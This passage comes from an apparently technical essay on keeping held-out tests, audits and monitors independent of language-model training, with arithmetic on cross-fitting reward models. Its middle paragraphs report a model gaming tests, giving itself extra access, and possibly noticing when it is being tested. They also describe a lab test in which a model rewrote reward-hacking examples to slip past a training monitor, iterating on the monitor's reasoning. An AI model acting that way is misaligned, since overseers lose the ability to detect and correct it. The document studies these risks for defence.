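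Neither method could replace a reward model, because both report averages for a whole model and reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. They are better suited to choosing between versions of a policy or deciding when to stop training. They save the most when a program or answer key does the grading, because if people have to judge each new policy's answers, every score needs new labels anyway. Old labelled answers held in reserve can still be used to test the reward model, but they become outdated as the policy changes.

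### Evidence of wear in language models

Few studies seem to have directly measured how quickly held-out tests become unreliable with reuse in language-model training. OpenAI reports that SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software-repair tasks, has become increasingly contaminated and no longer measures progress well. It blames flawed tests and leakage into training data, and recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Ladder wouldn't prevent leakage, which is a more direct problem than repeated scoring because a model that has seen the solutions can memorise them.

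A clearer example of feedback weakening a monitor is in Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic took examples of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to avoid detection. With one attempt, the model made some examples harder to detect, but none fell below the level that would trigger a severe warning. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the examples below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against this monitor. The result supports that policy because it suggests how much protection the monitor could lose if training used its feedback.

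### How laboratories reserve their alignment tests

Anthropic compares its approach to dividing data into training, validation and test sets. Its alignment audits and its monitoring of training and deployment serve as the test set. Developers don't train against these or repeatedly adjust a fix to improve the audit or monitoring results. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, they build a simple, separate evaluation that reproduces it and use that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. Anthropic also keeps public alignment tests out of training by searching for canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that mark a file as test material.

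This is stricter than a random split because the three sets differ in source as well as content. For example, early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as the model giving itself extra access. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised these behaviours. It designed the tasks to be unlike its evaluations and didn't adjust them in response to evaluation results.

The separation isn't complete, and Anthropic acknowledges that audit results influence training indirectly. Each time developers fix a problem found in an audit and run the audit again, they in effect query held-out data again. Counting these cycles would help outsiders judge how independent the final audit is, though this is an inference from the work on reusable holdouts. Under a related rule, Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise a model's written reasoning, so that it remains useful for monitoring,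 but a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) discloses an earlier, more direct case, in which developers made a few dozen training prompts for Claude Opus 4 with a tool they later used to audit it. Anthropic argued that the audit was still valid because there were so few prompts and the model's behaviour hardly changed, even in the areas they targeted. The tool also invents new scenarios as it runs, and the developers had since added dozens of new evaluations. These are good reasons to doubt that the model had memorised the audit. But new scenarios from the same tool could still share its patterns, so they wouldn't offer the same protection if training used the tool on a large scale.

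Reserving a test from training doesn't ensure that it catches the failures that matter, or stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, cites the possibility that models notice when they are being tested as one reason to be cautious about Anthropic's reassuring verdict on that model.

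### When a split is worth its price

A simple calculation shows when the benefit of cross-fitting exceeds the loss of data. Let s be the typical random error in an unsplit standard's scores, and b the typical error from own-sample influence. Suppose the two errors are unrelated and random error shrinks like 1/√n. Cross-fitting then removes b² from the mean squared error and adds s²/(K − 1), so it improves the scores when

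b > s / √(K − 1).

For a split to be worthwhile, own-sample influence, b, has to be larger than the random error with two folds, more than half as large with five, and more than a third as large with ten. A developer can roughly estimate b by fitting one reward model to each of two folds and comparing how the two models score the same labelled pairs. If the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers is much wider under the model that trained on the pair, own-sample influence is large. If the gaps are similar, the reward model is probably stable enough to use without a split.

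The calculation applies only when the policy trains on answers that also helped to build the standard. In ordinary RLHF, the policy trains mostly on new answers, so b is already close to zero and splitting would lose data for almost no benefit. A split makes more sense for methods that reuse labelled answers many times, especially if labels are plentiful and noisy. The developer should also be able to afford new labels before the policy has moved far, because the original folds can't provide an independent check on a policy that both helped to train.
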